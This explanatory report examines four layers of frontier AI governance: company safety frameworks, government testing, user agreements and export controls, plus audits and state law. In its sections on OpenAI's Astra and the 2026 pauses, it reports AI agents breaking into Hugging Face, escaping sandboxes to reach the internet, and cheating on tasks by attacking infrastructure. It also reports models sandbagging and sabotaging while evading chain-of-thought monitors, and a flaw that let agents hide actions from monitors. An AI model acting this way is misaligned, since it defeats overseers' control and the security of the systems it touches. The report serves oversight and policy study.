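# Layered governance of frontier AI: company self-regulation, government testing, user agreements and export controls

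## The four layers and the point at which each acts

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the leading versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of these abilities could also help an attacker break into a hospital's network, or a novice make a dangerous chemical.

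Frontier AI models are now subject to four kinds of control. Developers write safety rules for themselves. Government bodies test models, usually before release. Providers sell access under agreements that forbid certain uses. Export controls restrict who abroad may obtain the chips used to train and run models, and occasionally who may use the models themselves. Most of these controls are American, because most leading developers are American and the best chips depend on American technology. Nobody designed the four as a system, and each acts at a different point between the manufacture of the chips and the use of the finished model.

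### The path from chip to final use

Export controls act on the supply of the specialised chips used to train frontier models. Developers train these models on many thousands of chips in large data centres, and American firms, especially Nvidia, design most of the best ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of items that a seller may not send to certain countries without a licence for that particular transaction. BIS reviews each application, and for some buyers it starts from a presumption of denial. A customer can also use a chip without owning it, by renting time on it in someone else's data centre. BIS used to advise that selling computing power in this way was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, chips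 need a licence if they are going to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

During training, software runs text and other data through the model and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, so a thief who steals the file gets most of what the developer paid for.

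From this point, the company's own rules are the main control. Many leading developers have published a safety framework, which names levels of dangerous ability (capability thresholds) and the protections the company will have in place before it trains or releases a model that reaches them. These protections usually include security for the stored weights. A January 2025 export rule also required a licence to send the weights of advanced closed models abroad. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 chip rule deleted the requirement (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

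Before anyone outside the company sees the model, the developer's staff test it and use it in their own research. A usage policy written for customers has little bearing on them, and the developer already has its chips. Things can still go wrong at this stage, for instance when AI agents (models that work through a task by themselves) take steps nobody asked for and get around the limits their operators set. In October 2026, three federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents, from watching for unexpected activity to notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

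Government testing takes place as release approaches. The main American tester is a centre in the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the administration renamed it in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact for testing. The UK has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both measure how much a model could help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

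Safeguards are trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and account monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Evaluators can test a model with its safeguards on to measure how hard they are to beat, or with them off to measure what an attacker would gain by beating them or stealing the weights. The second measurement is arguably more important, but evaluators can make either one only if the developer provides that version of the model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not receive the two companies' new models.

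The developer then decides how to release the model, which determines how much anyone can control it afterwards. Most leading American developers sell access through their own servers. The weights stay on those servers, so the provider can block a request, close an account or withdraw the model from everybody. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Its developer cannot recall it, and a user with modest skill can retrain it to remove its refusals. The National Law Review describes this as the structural difference between the leading American models, to which the developer and increasingly the US government can cut off access, and the leading Chinese ones, which anyone can host anywhere. In a narrower kind of release, called trusted access, a provider offers a model's more dangerous abilities only to customers it has vetted.

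User agreements act last, when the model is in use. A provider's usage policy, the part of the contract that lists forbidden uses, binds the customer. That customer is often a business building the model into its own product, so the person typing may have no direct contract with the provider. The provider can see the request and the answer, but not what someone then does with the answer in a laboratory or on a network.

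A request alone often does not settle whether a model should answer it, because much useful knowledge is dual-use, serving both civilian purposes and military or harmful ones. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, worked with CAISSI on 600 chemistry questions of this ambiguous kind. It found that models answered most of the time even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A model that refused every such question would be useless to chemists, so Scale's more worrying result is that the models' willingness to answer did not follow the balance of risk and benefit in the question.

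### Promises, contracts and laws

The four layers also differ in how binding they are. A voluntary commitment holds only as long as the company chooses to keep it or fears the embarrassment of breaking it. A contract binds its parties, so a provider can enforce its usage policy only against its own customers. A law binds everyone within its scope, and the state can punish those who break it. Export controls have been law from the start. Safety frameworks and government testing began as voluntary arrangements and largely remain so in the United States, although some state laws and EU law now give legal force to parts of what companies promise.

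Some arrangements fall between the layers. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House accord, an agreement on internal controls and outside audits that has no legal force. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

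| Layer | Who writes the rule | What triggers it | Who checks | On a breach | Whom it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety rules | The developer | A model nears a capability threshold | The developer; some outside auditors | The company decides; fines under some state and EU laws | Developers without such rules; holders of copied weights |
| Government testing | Government and developer, by agreement | The developer submits a model | CAISSI, other US agencies, UK AISI | Usually no penalty | Before release, any developer that declines |
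| User agreements | The provider | A customer asks for or does something forbidden | The provider | Blocked requests, closed accounts | Anyone running downloaded or stolen weights |
| Export controls | BIS, under an act of Congress | Export of a listed item, or a BIS letter to one company | BIS and the exporter | Fines, prosecution, lost export rights | Americans at home; holders of published weights |

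### How the layers came about

The chip controls came first, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and for reasons that had little to do with unsafe models. Officials justified them in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), dated 7 October, by citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military planning and surveillance. They discussed AI as a Chinese ambition and a military tool.

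The export controls covered advanced chips, computers containing them, chipmaking equipment and some items made abroad. They also barred Americans from supporting certain advanced chip factories in China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security could do all this at once because Congress had already given it the authority in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, while none of the other layers had a comparable statute in place.

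The company layer took shape the following summer, when the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on 21 July 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) reports that the seven agreed, among other things, to treat model weights as core intellectual property and to publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do. They also promised that their own staff and outsiders would red-team the systems, which means simulating attacks to find weaknesses. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists biological and cyber risks among the subjects of this testing. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional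 Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a "bridge to government action".

Meanwhile, companies were turning general promises into written procedures. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These were the first safety frameworks in the sense used here, meaning that they set thresholds before a model reaches them.

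Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the AI safety summit Britain hosted in November 2023. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not require the results to be made public and did not cover every frontier company.

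President Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute was renamed CAISI but continued to do much the same work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Cyber capability brought the White House back to the question. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release and gave it only to the government and a few dozen companies. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the model had reportedly found flaws in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades. In May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI, and the press reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review before release.

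The order the president signed on 2 June was milder. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners". This release comes before the public one, though summaries often describe the window as 30 days before public release. A rejected draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also states that its provisions give no authority for compulsory licensing of new models.

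Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. That seems a little strong, since CAISI had signed agreements for such tests a month earlier. The NSA's role and the president's signature were the newer elements. Outsiders cannot easily judge how the framework works in practice, because the White House finalised it on 3 August without disclosing the document, the measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

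### The case for layering

The argument for several layers is that different people act at different times with different information, so a later layer need not repeat an earlier one's mistake. An official deciding on a chip licence acts before the model exists and can only guess what someone will train on the hardware. The developer knows the model best but has a financial stake in the decision to release it. Government evaluators have no product to sell, but they see the model briefly and by invitation. A provider monitoring its customers sees real use, which no test fully predicts, but only after release. If a company underrates a model's hacking ability, a government tester may catch the error, and if both miss it, account monitoring may still detect the first attacks.

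How far this holds depends on how many layers cover a given risk, which is often fewer than four. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released for download in June 2026, was judged by CAISI to be comparable to an American model about six months older. Anyone can run it without accepting an American provider's usage policy, and American developers' safety frameworks do not apply to it. CAISI could evaluate it, but the weights were already public. The remaining layer, chip controls, can slow a Chinese developer or limit how widely it runs its models, but does not determine what those models will do. When an American company is still using a model only internally, chip controls and user agreements barely apply, and the company's own framework is almost the only layer left.

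The layers also depend on one another. HSF Kramer doubts that the June framework is as voluntary as it looks, because ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to two new Anthropic models, and a developer that declines a review now has to consider that possibility. If so, export controls strengthen government testing. UK AISI has no comparable power over American companies, which may be part of why its access looks less secure. Dependence can also weaken the layers. Evaluators who rely on the access and information a developer chooses to give them may miss the same problem the developer missed, so that both layers fail for the same reason. The case for layering depends on whether the layers cover for one another's failures or share them, and that depends on how each one works in detail.

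## Company safety frameworks: thresholds, tests and decisions to release

In a safety framework, a company promises stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one. The three oldest frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, follow roughly the same steps but differ a good deal in how firm the promise is.

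### From a named danger to a published report

The company first decides which abilities to worry about. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk must meet five criteria before the company tracks it closely. There must be a plausible route from the ability to the harm, and a way to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must either take effect immediately or be impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI keeps a second list of abilities that it is still learning to measure, including sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test.

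Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel kinds. The third covers AI systems that an organisation relies on so heavily that they could sabotage it with lasting consequences, and the fourth covers the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, although no threshold in the policy required that decision.

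Next the company sets thresholds for the ability. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by giving a novice with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented danger, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known pathogens.

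Some thresholds are hard to define. Anthropic concedes that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". It considers research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient each year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double speed it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. Under the July revision, a steady overall rate of progress does not cross the threshold, however much of it is due to AI, even if progress would have slowed without AI tools.

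OpenAI begins with automated evaluations and sets in advance, for each one, a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. If the result is unclear, it can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores with everything else it knows and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

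Anthropic moved further away from fixed tests in 2024, when it replaced evaluations specified in advance with a general argument that a model is still well short of a threshold. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that under the first version it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. These lapses were minor, but an entry from February 2026 is more worrying because it shows that the tests are least decisive when a model is close to a threshold, which is when the company most needs them. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but it wrote that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

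If a model crosses a threshold, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI considers harm from malicious users and from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their operators' intentions. It can guard against malicious users with refusals, monitoring and vetted access. To address misalignment, it can offer evidence that the model follows instructions, or restrict what the model can reach and have people and other AI systems watch it. Staff present the safeguards and supporting evidence in a Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI never states what level of assurance it wants, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The text seems to support this objection, since two people could disagree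 about whether the same evidence is sufficient and both be following the framework.

The last step is to report. OpenAI publishes its test results and reasoning with each major release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, and adds a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information. Otherwise, it must obtain one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, asks for it.

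### Who decides, and what happens if safeguards are not ready

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who oversees it | The board and the Trust, usually after the decision | A committee of the board |
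| If safeguards are not ready | Promises delay in two scenarios, both involving models past the research threshold | No release at High; no further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| If a rival is less careful | No promise to delay | May lower its own safeguards, on three conditions |

At both companies, executives who are also responsible for commercial success make the final decision. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and the board and Trust normally learn of it afterward. The board and Trust must approve the decision only if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other companies are already creating.

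Google DeepMind's framework is broad but vague. Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only one of the twelve to cover all four risk areas they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. But they also found that it relies more than Meta's on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They gave it 12% for governance, the third-lowest score, compared with 35% for OpenAI's. An outsider would probably find it harder to predict what Google DeepMind will do when a model reaches a threshold than what OpenAI will do.

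OpenAI and Anthropic both take competitors' actions into account, but in different ways. OpenAI may relax a safeguard if it can confirm that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that relaxing the safeguard would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

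Anthropic's promises to delay depend partly on its competitors. It promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. It also promises to delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker. Neither promise covers what is arguably the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, or nobody can tell whether any are. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

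### GPT-6 Astra, from suspicion to release

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

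A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had classified its earlier models no higher than High, and had released the first High model only in February.

On 7 August OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access, and encrypted model weights. OpenAI also began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent, including its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts).

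OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) outlines the monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. A significant number of Astra projects were still on hold.

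By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to decide, and in *Path to Astra* (2026) it announced that the model met the Critical threshold and described the tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws discovered more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

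In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring would have to catch the rest, about one in twelve. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

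The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI at first gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, with vetted defenders to follow. It accepted the commercial cost of safeguards that, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

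OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to put anything incriminating there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could sandbag, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI points out that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to misbehave, and that Astra otherwise broke security rules less often than its predecessor. Even so, chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the safeguards OpenAI was relying on, had become weaker in the first model dangerous enough to need it at this level. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

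It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its own rule. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new requirements. Those requirements may have been the missing standard, written in a hurry, in which case OpenAI complied. But in 2025 OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August 2026 the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra using the threshold it had written in April 2025.

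The framework had some effect. OpenAI defined the danger before it appeared, told the public within a day, and delayed parts of the work at some expense. But OpenAI itself decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold, what standard the safeguards had to meet, and whether they met it.

### What a grade for a framework can show

If companies judge their own compliance, it matters how much discretion their promises leave them. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI tried to measure this by comparing the twelve published frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each framework was scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded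 as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
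| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The scores are very low partly because the companies are being measured against the practices of aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. The last row shows that a company that copied the best clause any of the twelve had written on each subject would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow from other industries without waiting for new science, yet the median score for having an executive dedicated to managing risk was zero.

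All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and almost none described a way to look for dangers not already on their lists.

These grades are for documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its document. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model's tests and limits) although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The grades also don't measure whether a process is any good, so a company can score well for having a threshold that is far too high to catch anything. The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts things like safety research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework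 of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind every score.

A grade is most useful as a measure of how easily an outsider could tell that a company had broken its commitments. Even by that standard, the top scores may be too high. OpenAI's framework came second, yet it can be read in two ways on what OpenAI had to do about Astra in August. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy came first, but Anthropic replaced it nine months after it took effect.

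### The dropped pledge and the pauses of 2026

That older version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was described in its own text as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. It made no exception for what competitors might do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with the two limited promises to delay described above. The stricter measures became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

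Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do together. If it stopped while others carried on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The worry about rivals has some basis. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised a framework at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), while Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess their models for safety before release, but this is a much weaker promise than to stop at a threshold.

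Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that another reason for it was that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if other companies did not. A critic in the discussion on the forum LessWrong thought Anthropic had in fact made that commitment. The critic wrote that the policy could have said so if the commitment had always depended on other companies, and called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

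The critic's reading of the old text is the stronger one. Whether the change was wise depends mainly on whether a pause by one company would do any good. If rivals would take Anthropic's place, honouring the old pledge would have hurt the company badly and done little for safety. But if a pause would shame or alarm others into slowing down, or prompt a government to act, the pledge was most useful in the very situation for which Anthropic withdrew it. Either way, the change damages credibility, because other companies and regulators now know that a company can withdraw such a pledge before having to honour it. To Anthropic's credit, it announced the change openly and explained it.

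Within months, however, companies did pause. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks, often by running code, and software rewards its successes. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

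OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed them. Anthropic also paused some of its training in 2026, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of the model.

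These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes slow down in a race. But the OpenAI pauses were short, and each followed an incident in which OpenAI lost control of its own models. A company in that position has selfish reasons to stop, because it could face lawsuits and angry customers, and its research systems are plainly insecure. The pledge that Anthropic dropped covered the harder case of stopping for a long time, while competitors continue, because of a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Anthropic wrote that this case had not yet arisen, and the pauses of 2026 do not seem to have changed that.

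These pauses also suggest that the wording of a pledge does not reliably predict whether a company will pause. Anthropic paused after it had dropped its unconditional promise, and in April it had added a sentence to its policy to make clear that it remained free to pause. OpenAI first paused because of a break-in, before it suspected that Astra had reached Critical. Both companies kept the power to decide when to pause and when to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that on 22 October the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its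 production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, and training had already been running for three weeks.

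## Audits and laws that hold companies to their promises

Most developers judge for themselves whether they have followed their safety frameworks, but outsiders can do part of that job. An auditor can inspect what a company does, a legislature can legally require the company to follow its framework, and a consumer regulator can treat a broken public promise as deception.

### The White House accord

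The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord concerns AI in general, despite its name. On the day of the signing, 29 September 2026, President Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, especially around cyber, biological and chemical threats, and will ensure that the models do not hack into systems. It will assign an internal team to check that these controls work, and bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to do the same. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make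 sure that the company fixes any problems.

Auditors check whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a company chooses to monitor only a tenth of what its agents do, an auditor can truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could in time give auditors firmer criteria.

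The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both companies had joined the voluntary commitments of 2023.

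AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that some of the six signatories were already doing part of what they agreed to, or had already promised to. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so it could also serve as a first draft of a statute, though Trump has ruled out federal regulation for now.

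On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how it will implement the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is softer. Each company "will aim to have" the committee meet by that same date to review its compliance, according to CNA.

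The order of these dates limits what the first round can achieve. Companies hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place, and the board committee may meet on the day of that deadline. The committee's first review can probably establish that a company has set up the required team and hired an auditor, but it can hardly establish that the controls work.

Nobody in government has a formal duty to follow this up. The task force, which Trump announced on 4 October as the Super Intelligence Force, has no stated role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. In practice it seems to have taken on some supervision, since its members negotiated the December dates. Its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has pointed to finance as a model, where regulators worked with the industry on ways to measure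 risk, but financial regulators can also fine a bank that ignores the result.

### What an auditor needs to see

Apart from the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the companies over a period of time instead of receiving a finished model shortly before its release. This promise could be worth more than the accord's audit clause, depending on what the evaluators are allowed to see.

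Auditors need access to models with and without safeguards, including models the company does not plan to release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and the September escape involved a research model. An auditor who had tested only products awaiting release would have had little chance of catching either problem.

The auditor also needs the company's records. In their pilot review of OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide from the monitors. To find that kind of flaw, an auditor has to study the monitoring system itself, compare its logs with what the agents did, and review both the alarms staff dismissed and those they acted on. Questioning a model doesn't reveal it.

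Some failures can be found only by people who can read company emails and talk to staff in confidence. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. Emails the newspaper saw showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. A technical test could show that a system was insecure, but not that managers had overruled staff who warned them.

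Finally, auditors need the right to return and check a company's fixes, and the right to publish. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they reported. When a client withholds records from a financial auditor, the auditor's opinion has to disclose the limitation, and in serious cases the auditor declines to give an opinion. An AI auditor could similarly list the models, logs and people it requested but was not given access to.

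Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Each additional person who can reach the weights gives thieves another way to get them, and a full report on how a safeguard fails also shows how to beat it. Embedding evaluators in the company helps, because they can study sensitive material on the premises without taking a copy. But people who work beside a company's staff for months may come to see things as the staff do. Embedding also gives outsiders a better view but little independence if the company can remove an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

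### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

California was the first American state to give frontier safety frameworks legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, secures its weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks of internal use, normally every three months.

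Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of critical safety incident require someone to have been hurt or a catastrophe to have occurred. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count only if it fit this exception.

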